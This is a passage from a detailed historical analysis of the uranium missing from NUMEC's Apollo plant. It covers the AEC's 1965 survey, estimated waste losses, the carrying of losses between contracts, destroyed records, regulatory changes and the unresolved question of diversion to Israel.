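To test NUMEC's data, the team picked 146 items at random and weighed them. Six weights had errors that evaporation or other recognized causes could not explain. The sampling plan allowed up to 12 such errors, so the team accepted the inventory. This was a reasonable test for careless weighing but a weak one for fraud. If someone had falsified ten of the 2,300 entries, the sample had about an even chance of missing all ten, and catching one or two would not have led the team to reject the list. Weighing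 also cannot show whether a can contains the right uranium, so the team sent samples from 34 of the items to an AEC laboratory in New Jersey. The laboratory's total agreed well with NUMEC's, but many individual results were far apart because the items were sludge, ash and other badly mixed residues. George later conceded to NUMEC that the stock of residues could be off by 5 to 10 kg.

### Seven hundred used filters

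Some of NUMEC's missing uranium might also have been in about 700 used air filters that the company had removed from its ventilation system and stored. The Oak Ridge office had not included them in its spring inventory, and in July 1965 NUMEC refused to accept that inventory. The company argued that measuring the filters accurately would be too complex and expensive, so the AEC should assign them a value equal to the difference between receipts and shipments on the Westinghouse contract. NUMEC would then correct the figure as it reprocessed the material. The Oak Ridge office rejected the proposal, which would have removed the gap from the books at once, whatever the filters contained.

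The November team measured the filters instead. It counted the main gamma ray of uranium-235 from each of 731 filters and compared the counts with those from two filters of known content. The total was about 6.5 kg. To check the method, the Y-12 weapons plant recovered the uranium from 22 of the filters. Its total agreed very well with the gamma readings, although some individual filters differed by more than the 10% the team had expected. Many held less than 10 grams, which is hard to measure with other radioactive material nearby. The filter measurement is probably the most reliable in the survey, and it showed that the filters could account for only a small part of the loss.

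NUMEC had already recorded 27 of the 731 filters on its books at 3.2 kg, and the team accepted that figure even though its own detector reading was 1.7 kg. This made the loss 1.5 kg smaller. Another 118 filters were still in use in the plant. The team assumed that each was half full, estimated that they held 0.54 kg in total, and left them out of the inventory, which made the loss slightly larger.

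The team also scanned 177 containers of burnable waste. The Y-12 check showed wide disagreement on the three boxes tested, because the boxes varied in shape and the team had no suitable standards. The team concluded that the boxes held so little uranium that even a large error would hardly affect the total.

### How the team estimated the known losses

The 84.2 kg of known losses has six parts, which the Atomic Energy Commission letter lists.

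| Cause | Uranium-235 (kg) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid waste | 58.0 | Tank samples since July 1960, extended back to 1957 |
| Exhaust stacks | 14.0 | One average reading applied to all the exhaust air |
| Clothing, shoes and laundry | 5.0 | A loss rate from Y-12 |
| Vault fire | 3.0 | NUMEC's records |
| Soil in the 1963 burial pit | 2.2 | Soil samples |
| Stored drums | 2.0 | Samples taken during the survey |
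| **Total** | **84.2** | |

Liquid waste makes up more than two-thirds of the total. The plant discharged several thousand gallons a day, and its staff kept a log of the radioactivity in each tank. The team asked NUMEC to convert the log into grams of uranium-235, then audited the result. The conversion depends on how enriched the uranium is, which nobody had recorded consistently, so the team assumed an average of 5 to 20%. This gave 54 kg from July 1960 to September 1965, or about 28 grams a day. The team added 4 kg for the earlier years by assuming a similar pattern.

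The samples were also doubtful. Staff drew them from a point 10 to 20% of the way up the tank, and the liquid was usually cloudy, so some uranium-bearing particles may have settled below the sampling point. The team thought the true discharge could have been as much as 15 kg higher, which would reduce the unexplained loss to about 79 kg. They did not discuss the possibility that sampling near the bottom caused an error in the other direction. If the particles were still sinking when a worker took the sample, the liquid there would have been richer in uranium than the tank as a whole, and the estimate would be too high.

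Three months earlier, Shapiro had told the commissioners that NUMEC's records showed a far smaller loss to the river, no more than 1 to 1.5 kg from uranium purification, and that the company double-checked its measurements. Commissioner James Ramey suggested that the records might be wrong. The two figures may not cover the same losses, because Shapiro was discussing one waste stream, probably during one contract, while the team counted all the liquid waste over eight years. But if his figure had been right for the whole plant, the unexplained loss would have been about 150 kg.

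To estimate losses through the stacks, the team applied an average reading of 110 radioactive decays per minute per cubic meter of air to the exhaust from 118 stacks and three large fans. It called the resulting estimate of 14 kg a minimum. AEC safety inspectors had noticed that NUMEC did not sample the stacks when releases were likely to be unusually high. The team saw no way to estimate how much higher the true average had been.

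The 5 kg figure for clothing and shoes has almost no connection to measurements at Apollo. Workers carried uranium out on coveralls and shoe covers, which a separate company washed. *Part 30 Inspection* (Hyder, 1965) reports that NUMEC owned half of that company. The company had no data on how much uranium washed out of the clothing, so the survey team borrowed a figure from Y-12 for the uranium lost per employee per working day through laundry, shoes and sewers, and adjusted it for Apollo's lower average enrichment. Divided among 225 employees and the working days since 1960, the 5 kg comes to about 15 milligrams of uranium-235 per person per day. That may be roughly right, but the team acknowledged in its report that no AEC operation was truly comparable.

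The 3 kg figure for the February 1963 vault fire came from NUMEC's own records. The inventory also included 0.7 kg in residues from the fire. If NUMEC calculated the 3 kg by subtraction, the figure may include uranium that was missing before the fire.

The soil estimate is easy to reconstruct. Samples from beneath the 1963 pit contained about 2 parts per million of uranium-235 to a depth of 10 inches. The team assumed that the 36 inches of soil in the pit were equally contaminated, which made a layer 46 inches thick over 5,540 square feet, or about 600 cubic meters. At a typical density of 1.8 tonnes per cubic meter, that is roughly 1,080 tonnes of soil, containing about 2.2 kg of uranium-235. The estimate does not include waste that NUMEC buried in 1961.

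The last 2 kg was still on the site, in about 1,500 drums of waste that NUMEC could not dispose of because it contained beryllium, a toxic metal. The team could equally have counted these drums as stock, which would have reduced the total loss to 176 kg and left the unexplained part at 93.8 kg.

Waste and other known losses would have to be 2.1 times the team's estimate to explain the whole gap, slightly more than the 1.9 times needed at Y-12. An error that large is possible for a plant with such poor records, but the team gave specific reasons for adding only about 15 kg, plus an unknown amount from the stacks.

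### Had NUMEC shipped more than it recorded?

Shapiro also suggested that NUMEC had unknowingly delivered some of the missing uranium to Westinghouse. He told the commissioners that the two companies had agreed fully on the uranium content of only two lots in 100, and that some of their results differed by as much as 5%. If NUMEC's laboratory measurements were consistently too low, each delivery would have contained more uranium than the paperwork showed, and the excess would have appeared as a loss at Apollo.

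The team compared the two companies' results for the uranium carbide particles that NUMEC had delivered, which contained about 713 kg of uranium-235. It confirmed that the results often disagreed, once by 258 grams of uranium. But the differences went both ways and almost canceled out. Over the whole contract, the companies' totals for uranium-235 differed by only 37 grams, or 0.005%. To explain the 52 kg, NUMEC would have had to understate its deliveries by about 7%.

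NUMEC's sampling was not ideal. Each particle had a carbon coating of about the same thickness, so larger particles contained a larger share of uranium, and they tended to rise to the top of the container, where a worker might scoop up a sample. Across 75 batches, NUMEC's results averaged less than 0.3% higher than Westinghouse's, a difference the team considered statistically insignificant. If real, the difference would count against Shapiro's theory, because it would mean that NUMEC had overstated its deliveries and lost about 2 kg more than the accounts showed.

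Both laboratories used the same chemical method, so an error in the method could have affected both equally and not shown up in the comparison. But each had checked its work against certified national standards and exchanged samples with other laboratories, so the theory fails for this product. These deliveries were only 5% of everything the plant had shipped, however, and the team did not run the same test on the rest. An understatement of 0.7% across all shipments would account for the full 93.8 kg. Customers normally made their own measurements and had to settle any disagreement with NUMEC, which makes such a consistent error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

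### Was the loss unusually large?

The General Accounting Office pointed out that the AEC had no standard for judging how much uranium a contractor should lose. The IAEA's present figure for measurement error at a uranium fuel plant, 0.3%, allows a rough comparison. Applied to the 14,693 kg received, it gives a standard deviation of 44 kg if every error persisted unchanged for eight years, or about 16 kg if the errors were independent from year to year. The unexplained 93.8 kg is therefore between roughly two and six standard deviations. NUMEC's large amounts of unmeasured scrap must have made its accounts less precise than the IAEA's figure implies, but measurement error is still unlikely to explain all of the missing uranium.

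The AEC also compared NUMEC with four other companies. Losses here are total losses, before deducting known waste.

| Company | Received (kg) | Lost (kg) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUMEC | 14,693 | 178 | 1.2% |
| Nuclear Fuel Services | 21,575 | 132 | 0.6% |
| Minnesota Mining & Manufacturing | 1,861 | 11 | 0.6% |
| Kerr McGee | 1,041 | 5 | 0.5% |
| United Nuclear | 23,142 | 67 | 0.3% |

NUMEC's loss rate was twice that of the next worst company. At Nuclear Fuel Services' rate, it would have lost about 90 kg. The team nevertheless concluded that NUMEC's loss was not so much larger "as to be unexpected", given the circumstances. The Westinghouse work was dusty, nobody had done it on a production scale before, and the company had to recycle a lot of material, losing some each time. These are real reasons for a high loss, but the team couldn't tell how much of the loss they explained,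 because NUMEC's records did not show where or when the uranium had disappeared.

Holdup may account for part of the 93.8 kg. The team mentioned holdup and contamination of the building as possible contributors but did not estimate either. It listed the material that NUMEC's staff could find and label, and advised the company to take an adequate inventory of in-process material in future.

### The verdict on diversion

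The team wrote that it could not say with certainty that nobody had diverted uranium, but that it had found "no evidence to support that possibility". It also gave several reasons why it considered diversion less likely. NUMEC kept its enriched uranium locked up, except for material in process, and visitors had to sign in and pass a receptionist or guard. Nobody had ever reported a missing cylinder or product container, and AEC inspectors had spent months in the plant without seeing anything suspicious.

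Most of these observations have little bearing on the missing 93.8 kg. The inspectors came to observe scrap recovery in July 1965, after the shortage had come to light, so they could not have seen an earlier theft. The intact set of cylinders and product containers is evidence that no whole containers were taken, but the losses arose in bulk material, and the team's remark about locks excluded uranium in process. Locks and sign-in sheets also do little to stop a manager who controls the keys and the records.

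Some independent evidence supports the claim about physical security. *A Safeguards Case Study of the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation Uranium* (Altman, Hockert and Quinn, 1980), prepared for the NRC, reconstructs how the plant was protected in 1964. AEC regulations at the time did not require companies to guard their uranium, but the agency's manual set standards for material it supplied under contract. In October 1964 the AEC stopped applying those standards to unclassified material held by companies that were liable for their losses. A special inspection in 1966 found that NUMEC still met the standards.

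The General Accounting Office also found no evidence of diversion and saw no reason to question the AEC's conclusion. But it offered no opinion on what had happened to the 93.8 kg, because the records were too poor to show when or in which part of the plant the uranium had gone missing. Seaborg told the chairman of the congressional atomic energy committee that nobody could unequivocally rule out theft or diversion. A less cautious version reached the public in September 1966, when the N.Z. Press Association's *Enough For Six Bombs* reported that an extensive investigation had concluded that the uranium was lost in normal processing and that nobody had diverted it to weapons.

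The survey's largest omission was the contents of the plant's shipments. By October 1965, NUMEC had sent about 8.8 tonnes of uranium abroad under 28 contracts, to customers in countries including France, Japan, Italy and the Netherlands. Most of it was slightly enriched, but two shipments of powder, one in 1964 and one in 1965, each contained 100 kg of uranium enriched to about 60%. Each therefore held about 60 kg of uranium-235, more than twice the IAEA's significant quantity.

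AEC officials had checked the paperwork for the foreign transfers to confirm that the quantities matched and the right people had signed. They did not weigh or sample any shipment, foreign or domestic, because that was not part of the AEC's control system. The agency relied on a review of NUMEC's internal controls and on the customer's measurements. The AEC acknowledged in its report that this approach depended largely on the honesty of both parties. A separate AEC review had found NUMEC's controls adequate, provided that the company followed them and nobody colluded to evade them.

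If a shipment held more uranium than its papers showed and the customer did not report it, the excess would be part of the 178 kg, and the team's work in November would not have revealed it. According to minutes that Mattson quotes, AEC staff told the commissioners in February 1966 that a shipper and a foreign government acting together could in theory ship more than the records showed, and that the accounting system might not reveal it.

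## How losses were carried from one Apollo contract to the next

AEC officials thought NUMEC had recorded smaller losses than it suffered on job after job, and had covered each shortfall with uranium from the next job. They favored this explanation over a falsified shipment. In February 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission (1966) told Congress that it was the "most probable explanation" for a 61 kg shortage on a Westinghouse contract. If so, that contract had absorbed losses from up to eight years of other work, which would explain why its shortage was so large but not where the uranium had gone.

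### A loss fixed in advance

When NUMEC bid for a job, its engineers estimated how much uranium the work would lose. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's survey report, the company recorded a loss only when it closed the contract, and then usually only the amount estimated in the bid. If an inventory before then revealed a larger shortfall, the staff did not change the ledger.

Suppose a plant does three jobs in a row. Each customer supplies 100 kg of uranium and each job actually loses 3 kg, but the plant records only the 1 kg loss it assumed in its bid. To close the first job, it has to return 99 kg as product and scrap, but it has only 97 kg, so it takes 2 kg from the second customer's uranium. The second job then ends 4 kg short, so the plant takes 4 kg from the third. The third job ends 6 kg short, and the shortage appears because there is no fourth job to borrow from.

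| Job | Real loss | Recorded loss | Taken from the next job |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9** | **9** | |

The third job seems to have lost 7% of its uranium instead of 3%, but the plant has lost 9 kg either way. Carrying a loss forward changes when it appears and on which contract, but not its size. If 2 kg of the first job's loss was stolen, those 2 kg would still appear as a loss, but on the third job's contract instead of the first's.

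The AEC considered Westinghouse the third customer. Hollingsworth (1966), the agency's general manager, told Congress that the Westinghouse contract had become "the final repository" of NUMEC's accumulated losses. The losses came to light because the contract ended when the plant held little other uranium, because NUMEC's accounting had improved, and because the AEC took inventory that April.

The AEC told Congress that NUMEC had valued its used filters at about 31 grams of uranium-235 each, while measurements supported only about 12. NUMEC had also estimated that contaminated equipment and buried waste held more than 50 kg, most of which was never found. Both errors made the stock of scrap look bigger than it was, which can let a loss go unnoticed from one job to the next, but neither shows that uranium moved between contracts. A better clue is that NUMEC had consistently returned a higher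 share of the uranium on its scrap recovery contracts than its later results suggest it could recover. The AEC could not tell whether the company had used Westinghouse's uranium to make up the difference knowingly or by accident.

### The Westinghouse contract

The Westinghouse Astronuclear Laboratory signed the contract in September 1962 to obtain coated uranium carbide particles for its nuclear rocket project. NUMEC's workers converted uranium hexafluoride to oxide, blended it with graphite, then pressed, heated and crushed the mixture. They melted it in an electric arc, ground the ingots, sorted the grains by size, rounded them in a plasma torch and coated them. Much of the material failed to meet the specification and had to be reprocessed, with further losses each time.

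NUMEC received 1,013 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 93% and delivered 713 kg as acceptable product. It had to return or pay for the other 300 kg within 180 days of completion, by April 28, 1965.

The first sign of trouble came well before that, in September 1964, when the AEC's Oak Ridge office took inventory and found 186 kg of uranium (all isotopes), almost a third less than the 274 kg in the adjusted books. The plant had kept running during the count, so some of the gap might have had a simple explanation. Oak Ridge postponed the audit that should have followed, to let NUMEC's new accountability representative settle in, and in December the two sides agreed to cancel it.

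As the deadline approached, NUMEC proposed moving the remaining Westinghouse uranium to its general supply agreement with the AEC. This would have carried the balance forward again and delayed settlement until NUMEC had processed the scrap. The AEC agreed on condition that a stocktaking first established the quantity and NUMEC paid for any loss. According to the General Accounting Office (1967), the stocktaking on April 30, 1965, found a loss of 53 kg, although NUMEC had declared only 33 kg. The November survey raised the figure to 61 kg, about 6% of what Westinghouse had supplied. After NUMEC had processed its scrap, the final shortage was 67 kg.

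The returns are the best evidence of mixing. NUMEC sent back more total uranium than it had received but 67 kg less uranium-235, so less enriched uranium from other work must have got into the returns. By late December 1965 the company had returned 231 kg of recovered scrap with an average enrichment of 89.55%, against 93.15% for the uranium supplied, a difference of 8.3 kg of uranium-235. The uranium still at the plant was far more diluted, averaging about 16%.

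These figures do not depend on anyone's memory, but there are two possible explanations for them. Westinghouse's uranium may have gone back to the AEC under other customers' names. It may also have left the plant through waste or theft, with other uranium returned in its place.

### NUMEC's explanation, item by item

On December 29, 1965, NUMEC's accountability representative, S. A. Weber, sent the AEC the company's own analysis. NUMEC then put the shortage at about 55 kg.

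Weber's first explanation was dust. He wrote that in such a dirty process it was "not inconceivable" that the job itself had lost up to 30 kg, or 3%. NUMEC had lost similar amounts on jobs with as many steps and less dusty material. The survey team thought a loss of about this size might be reasonable, but pointed out that some of the uranium should have been measurable in filters, waste solutions and the dust on glove box walls.

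The rest of the explanation depended on how NUMEC recovered scrap. The Westinghouse job had generated 542 kg of scrap uranium, and the recovery line also served many other contracts. The line used solvent extraction, in which a liquid draws dissolved uranium away from impurities. The first and last uranium through the line in each run came out too impure to use, and cleaning the line thoroughly between customers would have lost still more. NUMEC therefore kept each customer's scrap separate only until dissolving it, then ran the batches "heel to toe", one directly behind another, and divided the recovered uranium in proportion to what each customer had put in.

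Because the batches were mixed, NUMEC couldn't measure how much each had lost, so it assumed 1.5%. It later kept separate accounts for two large scrap jobs, which lost 4.1% of 108 kg and about 3.0% of 137 kg, an average of 3.5%. Weber applied this rate to the earlier work. The scrap jobs run alongside the Westinghouse contract contained about 470 kg, so they would have lost 16.5 kg instead of the 7 kg declared. If NUMEC still returned the full amount it claimed to have recovered, about 9 kg must have come from elsewhere, possibly from Westinghouse's scrap, which was in the same pipes. Including earlier scrap contracts raised the quantity processed to 1,020 kg and the amount by which losses were understated to 21 kg.

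Weber also cited two incidents from 1963. In July, a batch of Westinghouse oxide containing 24.5 kg of uranium-235 turned out to be slightly diluted. NUMEC scheduled it for return as scrap, but the records show a credit of only 19.8 kg to the contract. In October, a supervisor put a rush job of depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium, into a furnace that was processing Westinghouse material. The operator had only spoken instructions, and nobody had filled in a transfer form. A relief worker who didn't know about the depleted uranium took over, and it ended up mixed with material containing 2.5 kg of uranium-235.

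The table adds up the items, in kilograms of uranium-235.

| Item | Amount claimed | Without double counting |
|---|---|---|
| Dust and handling losses | up to 30 | 30 |
| Scrap jobs run alongside the contract | 9 | 9 |
| Other scrap jobs | 12 | 12 |
| Diluted oxide not credited | 4.7 | included above |
| Furnace mix-up | 2.5 | included above |
| **Total** | **58** | **51** |

The letter's figures account for 51 kg, which leaves 10 kg of the 61 kg unexplained, or 16 kg of the final 67 kg. Weber presented the two incidents as examples of how mixing happened, so their 7 kg belongs in the 21 kg. Counting the 7 kg separately raises the total to 58 kg. Also counting the 9 kg separately, although the 21 kg already includes it, raises the total to 67 kg. Either sum makes the losses look almost fully explained.

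Even 51 kg is a high estimate, because the 30 kg was an upper limit that NUMEC defined to include uranium in waste. By November the survey team had already credited the contract with 5.8 kg from the burial pits and with more from stored filters. Any part of the 30 kg that went into those pits or filters cannot also explain a shortage calculated after the credit. The 21 kg depends heavily on the assumed loss rate. It would be 15 kg at 3.0% and 27 kg at 4.1%.

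The survey team nevertheless saw a "high degree of probability" that Westinghouse's uranium had gone to other contracts in this way. The General Accounting Office thought the available data suggested losses over a period of years, but it could not rule out that the uranium had disappeared within the Westinghouse job.

Accepting NUMEC's whole case on mixing moves 21 kg from one row to another:

| | Received (kg) | Loss as recorded | Loss after moving 21 kg |
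|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse contract | 1,013 | 61 kg (6.0%) | 40 kg (3.9%) |
| All other work | 13,680 | 117 kg (0.9%) | 138 kg (1.0%) |
| **Whole plant** | **14,693** | **178 kg (1.2%)** | **178 kg (1.2%)** |

The Westinghouse loss now looks like a bad result on a difficult job. The plant's loss is still 178 kg, because the uranium returned under the wrong contract had already been subtracted from the total when it left the plant. A loss rate of 3.5% also doesn't show where the uranium went. If the earlier scrap jobs lost 21 kg more than NUMEC had declared, someone still had to find that uranium, whether in drains, ducts or drums.

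### The destroyed records

Production records might have settled the matter by showing how much uranium each batch contained at each step. The survey team asked for them for the Westinghouse job and others. The records NUMEC provided were of little use because nobody could match batches to dates or tell in what order they had gone through the plant.

The team then learned that many of the records no longer existed. Supervisors had destroyed them during a "clean up" campaign at the time of a strike, which lasted from January 1 to February 25, 1964. The survey report calls the destruction inadvertent but gives no evidence for or against this. The supervisors destroyed the records in the middle of the Westinghouse contract, more than a year before the AEC took stock and found 53 kg missing, so they were not reacting to that finding.

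The surviving records were little better. NUMEC had divided the plant into areas, and foremen were supposed to fill in a form whenever uranium moved from one area to another. A company official told the General Accounting Office that the foremen let the forms pile up and that some were lost or thrown away before anyone entered them in the ledger. NUMEC also took inventory of the whole plant at once instead of area by area, so even a complete set of batch records might not have revealed where the uranium went, though it would have given investigators a starting point.

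### Five years of warnings

AEC staff had been complaining about NUMEC's accounts since 1960. They had also been praising them.

| Date | Work by AEC staff | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | First survey | Asked for controls to show where losses occurred |
| 1961 | Second survey | NUMEC "meets the AEC requirements" |
| May–August 1962 | Headquarters survey | Incomplete ledgers, and no stocktaking for 14 months |
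| February 1963 | One-day visit | Performance "very commendable" |
| July–August 1963 | Detailed survey | Poor records of movements inside the plant |
| February 1964 | Survey of scrap contracts | Inadequate controls, and a threat to cut off supplies |
| April–May 1965 | Inventory and survey | 53 kg missing, controls inadequate |
| September 1965 | Two-day visit | System "capable" of satisfactory reports |
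| November 1965 | Headquarters survey | Internal records still incomplete |

The General Accounting Office noticed that long surveys of NUMEC found serious weaknesses, short visits ended in compliments, and the next long survey found much the same weaknesses again. In a day or two, a visitor could check whether NUMEC had set up a new ledger, but not whether anyone was keeping it properly.

Some of the warnings foreshadowed the later trouble. The 1962 team found a large backlog of scrap, much of it with no recorded uranium content and no clear link to a contract. The head of the AEC's nuclear materials division suspected that NUMEC's performance had worsened since 1961. The AEC did not send the company its findings until October 26, 1962, after NUMEC had signed the Westinghouse contract. In 1964 inspectors found more uranium than the books showed under some scrap contracts. An apparent gain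 on one contract would be expected if another customer's uranium was counted under it.

The agency's offices also disagreed about how strict to be. The New York office objected that headquarters had judged NUMEC by the rules for AEC-owned plants, and suggested using generally accepted business standards instead. The auditors could find no such standards for enriched uranium.

### Trusting the owner's wallet

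The General Accounting Office traced the problem to the AEC's 1955 decision to rely on financial liability and criminal penalties instead of imposing accounting and security rules. The agency had reasoned that a prudent business would look after anything so valuable, an idea officials called the intrinsic value concept. Under the criminal penalties, anyone who broke the main rules on nuclear material to help a foreign nation could face life imprisonment or death if the jury recommended it.

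AEC surveys of companies like NUMEC therefore served mainly to establish how much the companies owed. Hollingsworth acknowledged that, unlike surveys of the AEC's own plants, these surveys did not examine the nature and size of losses or what had become of the material. According to Mattson, minutes of a February 1966 briefing for the commissioners describe the accounting system as resting on a "presumption of honesty and financial responsibility".

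Making a company pay for its losses discourages carelessness, but it also gives the company a reason to delay recording them. NUMEC had an ongoing business and new contracts coming in, so it could defer a loss and pay for it later. Nor would the price have done much to deter a government seeking a bomb, which could easily afford the $300,000 for a significant quantity (25 kg of uranium-235 at $12,000 per kilogram). The threat of prison was a weak deterrent too if the records were too poor to reveal a theft.

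### What NUMEC paid

In November 1965 NUMEC agreed to pay $1,134,849 for the 94 kg of uranium-235 still on the Westinghouse account. It had a year to reduce the bill by returning uranium. It paid $500,000 in December, and 6% interest on the unpaid balance after that. It returned uranium worth about $301,000 and paid about $834,000 in total for the 67 kg it could not return.

Charges for holding the uranium, plus the interest, brought NUMEC's total payment to $928,700. *Mr. Conran's Allegations* (Cochran and Tamplin, 1977), testimony for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, describes this as a settlement of $929,000 for 67 kg, but about $95,000 of it was charges and interest. According to minutes that Mattson quotes, Shapiro said the company had already paid the AEC up to $1 million for losses in earlier years.

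The survey team had estimated that the scrap remaining on the contract held about 32 kg of uranium-235, but NUMEC returned about 27 kg in the settlement. Unless the other 5 kg was returned under yet another contract, the plant's total loss was closer to 183 kg than 178 kg.

The General Accounting Office thought the terms had reasonably protected the government's money. Charging interest from April 1965 would have brought in at most another $9,400. But the auditors noted that if NUMEC had used Westinghouse's uranium to cover shortages on other contracts, as it said, it had avoided paying for those shortages when they arose. The records were too poor to calculate how much the delay was worth.

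### NUMEC's answer to the auditors

In April 1967, NUMEC objected to a passage in a draft of the audit that it thought treated MUF as a loss. It said MUF was "merely a convenient means for expressing the uncertainty on a given inventory". The auditors changed the wording but rejected the definition. They were right to reject it, since MUF can also include unrecorded waste or stolen material, which better measurement would not remove.

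The company also denied ever engaging in unauthorized "commingling", or mixing one customer's uranium with another's, and blamed the AEC's 1964 complaint on a mislabeled container. This denial is hard to reconcile with Weber's letter, which attributed 21 kg of the shortage to mixing. NUMEC could reply that it had mixed scrap only after dissolving it and assigning the uranium to contracts, and that the AEC had since begun to allow this. But in its complaint, the AEC had cited a letter from NUMEC as evidence that the company had mixed uranium from contracts that prohibited mixing.

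NUMEC responded to the repeated warnings by arguing that tracing losses to particular areas was a "continuously moving target", so receiving the same recommendation again did not mean the company had failed. New processes did require new controls, but the AEC had been asking for basic ledgers and transfer forms. The auditors concluded that NUMEC had at best reacted to the AEC's prompting.

Among other changes, NUMEC suggested revising a sentence in the report about the company's failings to attribute them to the 1955 policy. It argued that financial responsibility had not given it the expected incentive to build an adequate system. This explanation favored NUMEC, but it was also close to what the auditors had found.

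### What the AEC changed

AEC officials took the survey's recommendations to Apollo on February 3, 1966. Shapiro readily accepted most of them, including a general ledger, forms for every internal transfer and a stocktaking at least once a year, but he objected to changing the company's books to match the November inventory. After more than two hours of private discussion, NUMEC's managers argued that the scrap figures were too uncertain, but they gave way two days later. This recommendation mattered most for carried losses, because a loss can't pass to the next period once staff reset the books to match the inventory.

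The AEC then changed its rules. In April 1966 it told its surveyors to establish the amounts and probable causes of losses at private plants. In May it decided to rely less on the material's intrinsic value and more on explicit requirements. Amendments approved in January 1967 required companies holding more than a minimum quantity to write down their accounting procedures, submit descriptions of them to the AEC and take inventory at least once a year. The General Accounting Office considered the change more urgent because companies could now own enriched uranium, which would weaken the AEC's control through contracts. In January 1969 the agency asked Congress for the power to fine companies that broke its rules, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Omnibus Legislation* (1969).

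The new rules set no size at which an unexplained gap counted as serious. In a later report, the General Accounting Office was still recommending numerical criteria.

NUMEC's accounts improved slowly. By late 1966 the company had carried out or begun 12 of the survey's 13 recommendations, but the AEC refused to accept its September inventory. NUMEC had understated its known losses, mislabeled containers and left out about 590 filters and packages of burnable waste, which it thought the AEC was going to measure. In spring 1967, half of NUMEC's uranium was in scrap, and the AEC postponed its check again.

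NUMEC reported a cumulative loss of 260 kg by the end of 1966, 82 kg more than the survey had found 14 months earlier. It had received about 7,060 kg in that time, so the loss rate was 1.2%, the same as before. These losses arose after the survey had exposed the old shortfalls, so carry-over is unlikely to explain them. They make it more plausible that the plant lost a lot of uranium in ordinary operation, but a constant rate does not show where the uranium went, and the AEC thought the reported figures were too low.

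The Atomic Energy Commission's *Information on Missing Special Nuclear Material* (1973), written to answer a question from a congressional office, attributes the missing Apollo uranium to understated process losses. It says the uranium went into waste, burials, pipes, filters and equipment. The reply cites no new measurements and leaves out Seaborg's earlier warning that nobody could unequivocally rule out theft.

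## Whether the Apollo uranium was diverted

Nobody has proved or ruled out that uranium from the Apollo plant went to Israel. Evidence that emerged after 1966 strengthened the case for both diversion and process losses. Workers who dismantled the plant found many kilograms of uranium-235 in its equipment and concrete, which makes large process losses more plausible. But the CIA came to think that NUMEC's uranium had probably reached Israel's nuclear weapons program, reportedly after finding traces of American uranium near Dimona, the site of Israel's main reactor. The agency still keeps most of its evidence secret.

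### What the dismantling crews found

The Atlantic Richfield Company bought NUMEC in 1967, and Babcock & Wilcox took over in 1971. The plant stopped processing HEU in 1978, and the company began dismantling it. Burnett (1982), the NRC's director of safeguards, summarized the results so far in a letter to the FBI.

| | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|
| Cumulative MUF, 1957–1978 | 463 |
| Recovered during dismantling | −95 |
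| Estimated to remain in walls and floors | −31 |
| **Still missing** | **337** |

Burnett's own figure for the missing uranium was 368 kg. Mattson later subtracted the 31 kg in the walls and floors, which leaves 337 kg still missing, more than 13 significant quantities. Of the 95 kg recovered, 71 kg went back to the Department of Energy as uranium oxide and the rest was buried.

The 95 kg is almost the same as the 93.8 kg that the AEC survey team could not explain in 1965. The journalist Seymour Hersh wrote in *The Samson Option* that the missing uranium had turned up when the plant was dismantled. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner in the 1970s who believes that Israel stole the uranium, rejects this in *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored* (2013). He points out that the plant kept losing uranium after 1965, so the recovered material should be compared with 463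 kg of losses, not 93.8 kg.

He is right that the match is a coincidence. If the 126 kg in the equipment, walls and floors built up evenly over 21 years, only about 50 kg would have been there by late 1965. The true figure could have been much higher, because deposits often grow fastest when equipment is new, or lower if most of the uranium was deposited in the busier 1970s. A breakdown by enrichment might have helped date the deposits, but Burnett gave only totals.

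Gilinsky goes too far in also concluding that the recovery has no bearing on whether anyone diverted uranium. The 1965 survey team did not estimate holdup. The dismantling showed that the building could hold more than 100 kg, so an innocent explanation for much of the 93.8 kg is more plausible than it was in 1966. The recovery doesn't rule out diversion, though, because the crews would have found the same deposits if a thief had taken the rest.

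### Did the loss rate fall after 1968?

Much of the case for theft rests on the claim that NUMEC lost an unusually large share of its uranium while Shapiro ran the company. *Highly Enriched Uranium*, the Department of Energy's history, gives the MUF for HEU at commercial plants in kilograms of uranium-235.

| Company | Before 1968 | After 1968 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUMEC, Apollo | 269 | 76 | 345 |
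| Nuclear Fuel Services | 155 | 170 | 325 |
| Babcock & Wilcox, naval fuel | 69 | 94 | 163 |
| Texas Instruments | 135 | −1 | 134 |
| United Nuclear, chemical operations | 61 | 44 | 105 |
| All others | 306 | 166 | 472 |
| **All commercial plants** | **995** | **549** | **1,544** |

Before 1968, NUMEC accounted for more than a quarter of total commercial losses. Afterward, Nuclear Fuel Services lost more than twice as much as NUMEC. Texas Instruments went from a loss of 135 kg to a gain of 1 kg, so Apollo was not the only plant where losses fell steeply.

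These figures are quantities, not loss rates. Calculating a rate requires knowing how much HEU each plant processed in each period, which the department's table does not show. To compare rates, the losses must also all be measured either before or after deducting known waste. The type of work matters too, because a plant that recycles scrap may process the same kilogram several times and lose a little each time, but receive it only once. For the years up to 1965, the AEC's comparison gave Nuclear Fuel Services a loss rate of 0.6%, half of NUMEC's. Without later throughput figures, nobody can tell whether Nuclear Fuel Services' 170 kg after 1968 was a better or a worse performance.

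Gilinsky claims that NUMEC lost more than 2% of its HEU throughput in the years through 1968 and less than 0.2% in the following ten years. He attributes these rates to records from the time but gives no throughput figures. Given the department's loss figures, the rates mean that the plant must have processed less than 13,450 kg of uranium-235 in HEU in the first period and more than 38,000 kg in the second.

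The low loss rate after 1968 probably results from how the department counted recovered uranium. Burnett's 463 kg covers the plant's whole operating life, so if 269 kg went missing through 1968, another 194 kg went missing from 1969 to 1978. The department's figure for the later period is only 76 kg, but its data run to 1996, and the difference of 118 kg is close to the 126 kg that the dismantling crews recovered or located. The department therefore appears to have subtracted the recovered uranium from the later losses, although some of it must have gotten stuck before 1969. If the plant processed 38,000 kg after 1968, a loss of 194 kg would be 0.5%, not 0.2%.

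The dating of the deposits also affects how much of the missing uranium belongs to each period.

| | Through 1968 (kg) | 1969–1978 (kg) | Total (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUF while the plant operated | 269 | 194 | 463 |
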